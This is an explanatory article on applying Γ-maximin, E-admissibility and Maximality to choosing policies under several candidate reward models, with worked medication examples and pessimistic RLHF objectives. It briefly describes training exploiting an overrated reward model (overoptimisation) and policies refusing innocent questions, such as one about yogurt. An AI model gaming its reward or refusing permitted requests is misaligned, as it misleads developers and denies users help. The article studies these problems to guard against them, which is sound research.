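# Choosing conservatively among candidate reward models: Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and Maximality

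## Candidate reward models and the three rules

Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and Maximality are rules for making a decision when the evidence does not settle how good each option is. Decision theorists developed them for a person who cannot assign a single probability to each way the world might be, and so uses a set of probability functions. Developers training AI systems face a similar difficulty. They score a system's behaviour with a reward model, a function they usually learn from human judgements, and the available judgements often fit several reward models that disagree about which behaviour is best. The options here are policies, which determine how a system acts or answers. Each of the three rules sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones without first choosing one reward model.

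### How the same data leave several reward models open

The developer of a language model usually starts from comparisons. A person sees a prompt x with two responses and marks one of them as better. The developer then fits a function R that gives a number to every pair of prompt and response. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) states in this form:

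P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting R means adjusting it to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing that the data could reveal. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. A more serious limit is that comparisons cover only some prompts and responses, and the data underdetermine the reward beyond them. If every rejected response in a dataset is obviously bad, a function that scores tidy formatting may fit the comparisons as well as one that scores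 truthfulness, and differ from it only on responses that nobody compared.

Reward models trained on the same data with the same recipe can still give different scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained one reward model, using a small language model, Gemma-2B-IT, and about 50,000 preference pairs from a public collection. They then added nine output layers ("heads") beside the original one, froze everything underneath, and continued training the ten heads separately on the same pairs. They scored the preferred responses in four test sets, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The variance across the ten scores averaged above 4 in every set. Constant offsets between heads would be harmless, so they also measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, which also varied substantially from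 head to head.

That means the heads differ by more than an offset. It does not show how often two heads rank a pair in opposite orders, because heads that agree on the winner can still differ on the margin. But the ten heads share one frozen base, and ten models trained separately from the start might well disagree more.

Reward models that nominally measure the same thing do sometimes give opposite verdicts. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Policies that put heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them.

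*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that a reward model's high accuracy on comparisons held back from training does not ensure good behaviour once a system optimises against the model. Accuracy can also be fragile. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* studies cases in which a rewording reverses the model's ranking of two responses, even though their substance and the human ranking stay the same. So a developer often has to work with a candidate set, which contains the reward models that the evidence leaves open. An earlier paper, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), computed policies for a "feasible reward set" that represented current knowledge of the reward.

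### Why an average is not cautious

Averaging the candidates' scores is the obvious way to combine them, but it is not conservative, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. If one reward model overrates an output while the others rate it accurately, the average still goes up, and training can exploit the faulty model.

Suppose five reward models score two outputs. All five give the first output 1, its true value. Four give the second output 0.2, also its true value, but the fifth gives it 5. Choosing by average score selects the second output, 1.16 to 1, even though it is worse. Choosing by lowest score selects the first, 1 to 0.2.

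Such an error would matter less if the system rarely produced the affected output. But training favours high scores, so it tends to find outputs that some model overrates. The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy problem of three possible responses, where the response with the lowest true reward also has a very uncertain estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates. A policy that optimised the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than a uniformly random choice among the three, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also took the variance of each estimate into account. Averaging over reward models also gives a single estimate per output, which doesn't show whether the models agreed.

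### Reward models as states of the world

The three rules come from a literature about probabilities, so applying them to reward models requires translating them. In that literature, a decision problem has a list of states, exactly one of which is actual, and each option has a payoff in each state. A credal set, which is a set of probability functions over the states, represents one person's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in which each probability function is one member's opinion and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes.

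For reward models, let state i be "model i is the right one". The payoff of a policy π in that state is vᵢ(π), its expected reward under model i, taken over the prompts that the system meets and the responses that the policy gives. A probability function over the states is then a weighting w = (w₁, …, wₖ) of the k candidate models, with no negative weights and a total of 1. The expected value of the policy under that weighting is

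V(π, w) = w₁v₁(π) + w₂v₂(π) + … + wₖvₖ(π).

The credal set, W, is a set of such weightings. If a developer will commit only to giving each of two models at least a quarter of the weight, W contains every weighting with w₁ from 0.25 to 0.75, inclusive. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, assumes that the credal set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every weighted average of any two of its members. The set in this example has both properties.

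The translation assumes that one of the candidates is right, or nearly right, and that the choice of policy does not affect which one it is. Troffaes calls this second condition act-state independence. It would fail if a deployed system changed what people value. The scores of different models must also share a scale, which comparisons alone do not guarantee.

The uncertainty here concerns values more than facts, a case that much of the original work leaves out. Seidenfeld (2004), in *A contrast between two decision rules for use with (convex) sets*, compares Γ-maximin with E-admissibility as rules for sets of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare all three rules and assume that the decision maker's values for outcomes are determinate. Treating "which model is right" as the state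 of the world meets this assumption, at least formally, because each policy then has a definite payoff in each state.

Other work explicitly lets utilities vary. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, treats imprecise probabilities and imprecise utilities together, and gives the example of a graduate who cannot judge precisely either her chances in medical school or how much she would like a physician's life. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, define their choice rule on a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. The rule permits an option exactly when it maximises expected utility for at least one pair. If the set combines every member of a convex set of probabilities with every member of a convex set of utilities, the rule coincides with E-admissibility. Most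 of the paper concerns a narrower case, in which the utilities of two reference outcomes are fixed.

Expectation is linear, so the sum of a policy's expected rewards weighted by w equals its expected reward under the blended reward function w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. A set of weightings over reward models is therefore also a set of utility functions, and E-admissibility permits the same policies whichever way the set is described.

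### The three rules

The menu M is the list of policies available in one decision, and L(π) is the lowest value of V(π, w) over all w in W.

Γ-maximin chooses a policy whose lowest expected value is highest. It permits π if

L(π) ≥ L(ρ) for every ρ in M.

Troffaes compares this to a game against an opponent who picks the worst weighting for the policy. L(π) does not depend on which other policies are available, so the rule ranks all policies on a single scale.

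E-admissibility is the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the E stands for expectation. It permits a policy if at least one weighting in the set ranks it first, or joint first, among all the options:

there is a w in W such that V(π, w) ≥ V(ρ, w) for every ρ in M.

Maximality, which the literature associates with Peter Walley and Amartya Sen, permits a policy unless some single alternative is better according to every weighting:

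there is no ρ in M such that V(ρ, w) > V(π, w) for every w in W.

E-admissibility and Maximality differ in the order of "some" and "every". A policy is E-admissible if there is a single weighting on which it does at least as well as every rival. It is maximal if, for every rival, there is some weighting on which it does at least as well as that rival, and this weighting may change from rival to rival.

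When W contains a single weighting, all three rules reduce to maximising expected value, as Schervish and colleagues note. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) says the same of E-admissibility and Maximality, and calls them "otherwise fundamentally different".

Before applying the rules, Troffaes removes every option for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The definitions above follow Schervish and colleagues and omit this step. The step can change a verdict only if W contains a weighting that gives some model zero weight.

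### Three policies and two reward models

Schervish and colleagues illustrate the rules with three bets on two states, and Seidenfeld and colleagues repeat the example. The example carries over directly to two reward models. Suppose a system answers questions about medication. Policy A gives full details, policy B sends the user to a doctor, and policy C gives a short general answer. Model 1 rewards thoroughness and gives A an expected reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Model 2 rewards caution and gives A 0 and B 1. Both models give C 0.4. The weight on model 1, w₁, lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

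| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Value at w₁ = 0.25 | Value at w₁ = 0.5 | Value at w₁ = 0.75 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Γ-maximin picks C alone, because its lowest value of 0.4 exceeds the 0.25 of A and of B.

E-admissibility gives the opposite answer, permitting A and B and rejecting C. The value of A is w₁ and the value of B is 1 − w₁, so A comes first when w₁ is at least 0.5 and B comes first when it is at most 0.5. C could come first only if w₁ and 1 − w₁ were both at most 0.4, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

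Maximality permits all three policies, because none is better than another under every weighting in the set. A is worth only 0.25 when w₁ is 0.25, so it does not beat C there, and B likewise does not beat C at the other end of the set. The ranking of A and B reverses at w₁ = 0.5, and C is worse than each of them under some weightings.

Maximality does reject options on other menus. Troffaes considers six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin selects only the fifth bet, which pays 2.35 whatever happens. E-admissibility permits only the first three, and Maximality permits those three and the fifth. Maximality rejects the fourth bet, which pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, because the fifth is worth more at every probability in the range. The fourth bet is worth at most 2.30, when the chance of heads is 28%.

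Instead of choosing one policy outright, the developer can use a mixed policy, which picks between other policies at random with fixed probabilities. Let D be the mixed policy that follows A or B with probability one half each. Its expected reward is 0.5 under both models, so it scores (0.5, 0.5). D either supplies full details or sends the user to a doctor, and never gives the short general answer that C gives. The verdicts above apply when only A, B and C are available, and adding D changes some of them.

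### Two senses of "conservative"

People who train AI systems usually call a method conservative when it avoids bad outcomes. Coste and colleagues use the word this way for worst-case optimisation, which scores each output by the lowest score any reward model in an ensemble gives it. Γ-maximin is conservative in the same sense, because it chooses a policy that earns a reward of 0.4 whichever model is right over one that might earn 1.

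"Conservative" has a different meaning for choice functions, which take a menu of options and return the permitted ones. A conservative choice function is slow to reject options. In an example from *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020), a company faces a menu for which it has no earlier choice to guide it, and the conservative response is to reject nothing. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) makes this precise by calling one choice function at least as uninformative as another if, on every menu, it keeps every option the other keeps.

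Maximality is conservative in this second sense, and Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, proves a general result that explains why. For any transitive preference relation, some choice functions never permit an option when the menu contains something preferable to it. Of these, the one that rejects the least permits every option that has nothing preferable to it on the menu. When the relation is "better under every weighting", that choice function is Maximality.

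Bradley also cautions that permitted options need not be equally good. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu has not judged the remaining dishes equally good. If Maximality permits A, B and C, this means only that no alternative beats any of them under every weighting.

A rule can be conservative in one sense but not the other. Maximality permits A, which earns nothing if model 2 is right, so it doesn't protect against that outcome. Γ-maximin does, but it rejects two of the three policies. Troffaes observes that Γ-maximin usually selects a single decision even under complete ignorance, whereas Maximality and E-admissibility never permit more options when the credal set shrinks, and often permit fewer. E-admissibility is harder to call conservative in either sense, because in the running example it rejects C, the policy with the highest worst-case reward, which Maximality keeps.

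## The case for Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin ranks every policy by its lowest expected value, L(π), which gives an optimiser a quantity to increase during training. On a finite menu, at least one policy has the highest score. Policies can tie. If A and B are the only options in the medication example, both score 0.25 and the rule permits both. When the set of weightings is closed, the rule never chooses a policy if some alternative is better under every weighting, a property that Schervish and colleagues attribute to all three rules.

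### What the floor guarantees

L(π) is a minimum over W, so if W contains the true reward, the policy's average reward cannot be lower than L(π).

The guarantee depends on what W contains. In the medication example, w₁ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so W contains blends of the two models but neither model alone. Policy A earns at least 0.25 if the true reward is one of those blends, but 0 if model 2 alone is right. To protect against that case, a developer has to let W contain every weighting. L(π) is then the smallest of v₁(π), …, vₖ(π), because a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest value being averaged. This lowers L to 0 for A and B and leaves it at 0.4 for C.

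The floor also applies to an average over prompts and responses, so a policy with a floor of 0.4 can still give some very bad answers.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

The appeal of a guarantee does not explain why a reasonable person should rank everything by its worst case. The best-known answer comes from economics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment about two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. A winning bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between betting on black and on red within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

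No single probability function fits these preferences. Preferring a bet on black from A to one on black from B implies that black has a probability below 0.5 in B. The same preference for red implies that red is also below 0.5, but the two probabilities must sum to 1. A set of probability functions can fit the preferences if the person values each bet by its lowest expectation. If every proportion is possible in urn B, each bet on B has a lowest expectation of $0, compared with $50 for each bet on A.

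Gilboa and Schmeidler then ask which general conditions on preferences lead to this rule. They work with acts, which are options that yield a lottery over outcomes in each state. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. The conditions are:

- The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. This is certainty-independence.
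- If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- If f is at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good overall.
- If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is uncertainty aversion.

A person's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability functions such that the preferences rank acts by their lowest expected utility across the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler published this theorem in 1989.

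Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger independence condition, under which mixing with any act preserves the ranking. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, explain what is wrong with it using two acts that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1) across the two states, like A and B in the medication example. A person who knows nothing about the states may rank the two acts equally, by symmetry. Mixing each act half and half with A leaves A unchanged but turns B into D, which pays 0.5 whichever model is right. Full independence therefore requires indifference between A and D. But D removes all the uncertainty that A leaves, so preferring D seems reasonable.

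Mixing with a constant act offers no such hedge. An equal mixture of A and C has a lowest value of 0.325, and so does an equal mixture of B and C. This is why Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only for mixtures with constant acts.

Their proof also shows where the set of probabilities comes from. For each act f, there is a constant act that the person finds equally good, and I(f) is the utility of that constant act. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to I, and that doubling every payoff doubles I. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. A separation theorem then gives, for each act f, a probability function under which f has expected utility I(f) and every act g has expected utility at least I(g). The set consists of these probability functions and the limits of their averages,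 and I(f) is the minimum expected utility of f over the set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probability functions from a person's preferences, whereas a developer starts with a set of reward models that fit some data. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their axioms then imply Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which minimises the greatest expected loss. In *Attitude toward imprecise information* (2008), Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues also start with a set of probability functions given as information.

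### How extreme the rule is

Gilboa and colleagues give another argument for Γ-maximin, which starts from preferences that a person could justify to others. These preferences may be incomplete, because the person can show that f is at least as good as g only if this holds under every probability function in the set. In the medication example, this leaves A, B and C unranked, although someone still has to choose one of them.

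They therefore ask how to complete the ranking. The Consistency condition requires the complete ranking to respect every justified preference. The Caution condition requires it to rank a constant act at least as high as an uncertain act unless the person can justify the claim that the uncertain act is at least as good. If the complete ranking also satisfies certainty-independence and some basic conditions, it must be the maxmin ranking over the same set. Uncertainty aversion follows from these conditions, so it needs no separate axiom.

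Caution is much harder to accept than Consistency. Suppose a policy earns 0.26 under both models. A is worth between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the weighting, so it is worse than the constant policy under some weightings. Caution therefore ranks the constant policy at least as high as A. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the condition is demanding and that the resulting rule is extreme when the set of probability functions represents hard evidence. Without Caution, the person can take the minimum over a smaller set, which makes the rule less severe but ignores some possibilities that the evidence leaves open.

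### A set of utility functions

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem the utility function is fixed and the probabilities vary. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, treats the reverse case, in which the probabilities are known and the value of each outcome is in doubt. He considers preferences over lotteries on a set of outcomes and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a set U of utility functions to exist such that

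p is at least as good as q exactly when min over u in U of E_p[u] ≥ min over u in U of E_q[u].

For a given prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses and a reward model is a utility function on those responses. Maccheroni's formula is then Γ-maximin over reward models, and it doesn't require treating "model i is right" as a state of the world.

Here too, the main departure from expected utility is a preference for mixtures. In *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) describes Maccheroni's model as the dual of Gilboa and Schmeidler's and explains this preference with two outcomes, x and y. The person is unsure how good either is, and x is worth a lot precisely when y is worth little. A pessimist who picks x expects x to be the bad one, and likewise with y. Tossing a coin to choose between them at least leaves a chance of getting the better outcome.

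Cerreia-Vioglio also shows that a worst-case formula still represents preferences over lotteries under weaker assumptions. It is enough that the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is never worse than either. The formula transforms the expected utility under each utility function, for example into a sum of money, and then takes the lowest result. Maccheroni's version, which has no transformation, needs further conditions. For reward models, it also requires comparable scales.

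People seem to value randomisation to some extent. Cerreia-Vioglio cites a review by Camerer and Ho in which almost all of twenty experiments found that people were not indifferent to mixing. In half of them, most of the departures from indifference were consistent with his mixing condition. This supports the condition as a description of behaviour but does not show that a developer ought to adopt it.

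### Why the rule does not lead to a sure loss

Someone whose preferences violate full independence might be exploitable. The standard test is whether a series of trades, each acceptable to them, could leave them worse off whatever happens. Seidenfeld proves that this cannot happen to someone whose unconditional preferences, those held before any new information arrives, follow Γ-maximin.

A person who accepts a trade only if it does not lower L cannot be led into a sure loss. Suppose they start with holdings H₀ and trade to H₁, H₂ and eventually Hₙ. No trade lowers L, so L(Hₙ) ≥ L(H₀). If the trades produced a sure loss, Hₙ would pay less than H₀ in every state. Its expected value would then be lower under every probability function in the set, so L(Hₙ) would be lower than L(H₀), which is a contradiction.

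The person is also safe if they judge each bet separately, without considering what they already hold. The lowest value of a sum is at least the sum of the lowest values:

L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

If every bet the person accepts has a lowest value of at least 0, so does the whole collection, which means the collection cannot lose money in every state. For example, one bet pays 1 if model 1 is right and another pays 1 if model 2 is right, with w₁ between 0.25 and 0.75 as before. The person will pay at most 0.25 for each bet, so at most 0.50 for the pair, which is certain to pay 1. They will sell the bets for no less than 0.75 each, or 1.50 for the pair.

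The drawback of this safety is that a person who judges the two bets separately refuses both when they are offered at 0.30 each, and so misses a certain profit of 0.40. The proof also doesn't cover what happens once new information arrives.

### The max-min training objective

To train a policy by Γ-maximin, a developer replaces the single reward model in the usual objective with a minimum over the candidate set 𝓡:

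maximise over π: min over R in 𝓡 of E[R(x, a)] − β·KL(π, π₀).

The expectation is over prompts x and the policy's responses a to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β sets how strongly to penalize that movement.

Repeatedly training on the reward function that is worst for the current policy may not converge. In the medication example, with β = 0, the worst weighting for A is w₁ = 0.25, under which the best policy is B. The worst weighting for B is w₁ = 0.75, under which the best policy is A. If each round switches completely to the best policy, training alternates between A and B, although the best mixed policy is their average, D. To avoid this, the training procedure has to take small steps or average over its steps.

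For some candidate sets the inner minimum has an exact formula. Suppose the reward is linear, R_θ(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of weights on them. The data give an estimate θ̂ and an ellipsoidal confidence set around it:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ c².

The matrix Σ measures how much the comparisons reveal about each direction in feature space. For each comparison, the developer takes the difference d between the features of the preferred and rejected responses and adds d dᵀ to Σ. The developer also adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep Σ invertible. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions in which the compared responses often differ and wide in the others.

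Let φ(π) be the policy's average feature vector, so that its expected reward is θ·φ(π). Write θ = θ̂ + δ and u = Σ^(1/2)δ. The constraint becomes ‖u‖ ≤ c, and the part of the reward that depends on the error is

δ·φ(π) = u·Σ^(−1/2)φ(π).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at least −c‖Σ^(−1/2)φ(π)‖, and it reaches that value when u points directly away from Σ^(−1/2)φ(π) and has length c. Therefore

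L(π) = θ̂·φ(π) − c√(φ(π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(π)).

The worst case equals the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose two features each have an estimated weight of 1, Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and c = 1. Policy P has features (1, 0), so its estimate is 1 and its penalty is 0.1. Policy Q has features (0, 1.2), so its estimate is 1.2 and its penalty is 0.6. Γ-maximin chooses P because its worst case is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for Q, even though Q has the higher estimate.

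The penalty also limits how much the developer can lose by being cautious. Leave out the KL term, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises L, ρ any other policy, and v* the expected reward under the true θ. If the true θ lies in the ellipsoid, then

v*(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(ρ) ≥ v*(ρ) − 2 × (penalty of ρ).

The first step is the floor guarantee, and the second holds because π̂ maximises L. The last holds because the estimate for ρ is off by at most ρ's penalty, and L subtracts that penalty again. So if the data cover some good policy well, π̂ is nearly as good, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Maximising the estimate alone does not guarantee this. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a pessimistic training method, for the case of finitely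 many prompts and responses.

### What a reference output does

The penalty can fail if the confidence set includes uncertainty about the reward's additive constant, which comparisons leave undetermined. If the example includes a third feature that equals 1 for every response, with an estimated weight of 0 and an entry of only 0.01 in Σ, that feature adds 100 to the quantity under the square root for both policies. The penalties become about 10.00 for P and 10.02 for Q. They are now so close that the verdict switches from P to Q, which has the higher estimate, even though uncertainty about the constant is irrelevant to the choice.

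Pessimistic methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoid this by measuring each policy against a reference output or policy. They maximise the lowest value of

θ·(φ(π) − φ_ref),

where φ_ref is the average feature vector of the reference. The constant feature cancels, and if the reference has 0 for the other two features, P again wins by 0.9 to 0.6. Cerreia-Vioglio's statement of Maccheroni's model has a similar device: every utility function in the set gives the value 1 to the same fixed outcome.

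Using a reference changes the guarantee. The reference policy itself always scores exactly 0, so if it is on the menu, the chosen policy scores at least 0. It is then at least as good as the reference under every candidate. But the choice of reference can affect which policy wins, as the medication example shows:

| Policy | Lowest value | Lowest gain over C | Lowest gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
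| A | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | −0.35 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

C has the same reward under both models, so subtracting its reward lowers every score by 0.4 and doesn't change the ranking. If A is the reference, A wins, because every alternative is worse than A under some weighting. Using A as the reference protects the status quo, even though A has a lower floor than C or D. A developer who wants a high absolute floor therefore needs a reference that gets the same reward under every candidate model.

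Barla and colleagues use the average response in the data for this purpose. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and derive a reward function from each, based on how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting model does. They subtract from each reward its average over the responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data, then take the lowest resulting reward for each response. A response keeps a high probability only if no policy makes it unlikely after this adjustment.

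*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) uses a penalty that resembles the one derived above. It penalises a response according to its Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where those responses vary little. The paper reports that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that representation.

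### The worst case of a policy and the worst case of each output

The max-min objective takes one minimum for the whole policy. Many practical methods take a minimum for each output and then average, among them the one by Barla and colleagues and the worst-case optimisation (WCO) that Coste and colleagues study. For a single prompt, the two values are

whole policy: min over R of Σₐ π(a)R(a)

per output: Σₐ π(a) · min over R of R(a).

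The per-output value is never higher. The two are equal if the same reward model gives the lowest score to every output the policy produces, and they differ when the models' low scores fall on different outputs.

The ranking of the mixed policy D depends on whether the worst case is taken over whole policies or for each output. Suppose A, B and C each consist of one response to one prompt. As a whole policy, D scores 0.5, because its two halves balance under every weighting, so it beats C at 0.4. Per output, full details and the referral to a doctor each score 0.25 at worst, so D averages 0.25 and loses to C. Coste and colleagues' formula takes the minimum over the models instead of over the blends in W, which lowers D to 0 and leaves C ahead.

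The value of 0.25 for D comes from a reward function that gives both responses 0.25. No blend of the two models does this, because a blend that gives full details w₁ gives the referral 1 − w₁, so the two scores always add up to 1. The per-output form implicitly uses a larger set of reward functions, in which each output's score can vary independently between the lowest and highest candidate scores for that output. Over that larger set, the whole-policy and per-output values are equal.

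In terms of Troffaes's game, an opponent facing the whole policy must choose a weighting before the policy draws its response, while an opponent facing WCO chooses after seeing the response, so randomising gains nothing against WCO's opponent. WCO maximises ordinary expected reward under one pessimistic reward function, R⁻(x, a) = min over i of Rᵢ(x, a). It therefore satisfies full independence over policies and never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts. Anyone persuaded by the hedging argument for Γ-maximin has a reason to prefer the whole-policy form, unless they also believe that the errors on different outputs are unrelated.

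One advantage of the per-output form is that it gives each response a score, which a developer can use directly in reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several sampled responses. Coste and colleagues add that WCO has no settings to tune, though they warn that its caution can reduce performance. The per-output floor also remains valid under more kinds of error. The whole-policy floor is valid only if at least one model does not overrate the policy on average, whereas the per-output floor holds even when every model overrates the policy, provided that each output has at least one model that does not overrate it.

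The choice also depends on whether good answers can make up for bad ones. If model 2 is right, D gives half of its users an answer worth 0 and the other half an answer worth 1. The whole-policy form treats this as equivalent to giving everyone an answer worth 0.5. A developer who regards each bad medical answer as a separate failure would reject that equivalence, and so has a reason to choose C.

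## The case for E-admissibility

E-admissibility rules out C, the option Γ-maximin recommends in the medication example, because no weighting in W ranks C first, even though it has the highest floor. Levi proposed E-admissibility in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and *Hard Choices* (1986).

### Suspending judgement

A developer may use a set of weightings because they have one definite weighting but cannot state it precisely, or because they have thought it through and found no good reason to rule out any weighting in W. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) calls the first kind of judgement "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate".

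A developer with a definite but unstated weighting can already reject C, because under any weighting either A or B beats it.

Levi holds someone who suspends judgement to the same standard. Every weighting that this person has not ruled out is permissible for evaluating the policies, so a policy stays open if it comes first under at least one of them, and C does not come first under any. Levi compares this to belief, where nobody should judge a claim true after ruling it out as impossible, however unsure they are about the remaining claims.

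C comes second when w₁ is below 0.4 or above 0.6 but last in between, so it is not reliably second best either. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that Levi calls such an option "second worst".

Levi also argues for suspending judgement in the first place. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, he claims that anyone who defends a change in their prior probabilities begs the question unless they allow indeterminacy. Two developers who disagree about how much weight caution deserves face this problem, because neither can settle the dispute by using their own weighting.

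Sensible people often choose options that they know are not the best, and Levi's argument can allow this because it requires only that some weighting of the models supports the policy. Suppose C were worth 0.6 under both models. A earns 1 under model 1 and B earns 1 under model 2, so C would not be best under either. But a developer who gives the models equal weight should choose C, because its expected value is 0.6, while A and B each have an expected value of 0.5.

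When C is worth 0.4, uncertainty about the weighting does not by itself justify choosing it. A developer who assigned probabilities to the weightings in W could average them, but W is convex, so the average is also in W, and C is not the best option under any weighting in W. Anyone who defends C therefore has to value its guaranteed minimum for its own sake.

### What comparisons between pairs leave out

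Levi's main complaint about the rival rules is that they ignore how good the options are. He describes two gambles on opposite outcomes, each of which wins $55 or loses $45, and a third option that pays nothing. He then changes the stakes so that each gamble wins $45 or loses $55. Only E-admissibility responds to the change. The medication example behaves in the same way if C's value rises from 0.4 to 0.6:

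| Value of C under both models | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | C | A, B | A, B, C |
| 0.6 | C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

At 0.6, C is best whenever w₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximality does not distinguish the two cases because it compares policies two at a time, and in both cases C beats A under some weightings and loses to it under others. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, call Maximality a local criterion and E-admissibility a global one, because E-admissibility needs information about the whole menu.

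A drawback of E-admissibility is that it produces an unusual pattern of choices. When C is worth 0.4, E-admissibility permits C if the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but rejects it if both are available. This would be inconsistent for someone with a complete ranking. Levi replies that permitting a policy doesn't commit anyone to judging it best, only to accepting that it ranks first under some permissible weighting. Some weightings favour C over A and others favour C over B, but none favours C over both. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, and that because robustness depends on context, such choice legitimately violates standard consistency conditions.

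### Independence without a complete ranking

Γ-maximin keeps a complete ranking of policies but gives up full independence, whereas Seidenfeld and colleagues keep full independence and replace the ranking with two conditions on rejection. A rejected option must stay rejected when options are added to the menu, and also when other rejected options are removed.

Their version of independence concerns menus. If a developer mixes every policy on a menu with the same extra policy σ, in the same proportions, the verdicts must not change. E-admissibility satisfies this condition because expected value is linear. If α is the share of the original policy in each mixture, then for any weighting w

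V(απ + (1 − α)σ, w) − V(αρ + (1 − α)σ, w) = α[V(π, w) − V(ρ, w)].

Each weighting therefore ranks the mixtures exactly as it ranked the original policies. If we mix each of A and B half and half with A, A stays the same and B becomes D. Both policies remain E-admissible, but Γ-maximin then rejects A.

A further axiom explains the rejection of C. If a policy would be unacceptable on a menu that included every mixed policy, it must be unacceptable on the original menu too. Maximality violates this axiom because it rejects C when D is available and permits C otherwise. Seidenfeld and colleagues support the axiom with David Pearce's theorem that if no probability function makes an option best, some mixture of the other options does better in every state. In the medication example, any mixture of A and B that uses A between 40% and 60% of the time beats C under both models.

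They prove that a rule satisfies all their axioms if it permits exactly the options that are best under some pair of a probability function and a utility function. The converse they prove is slightly weaker, because the utilities that the axioms yield may differ a little between states.

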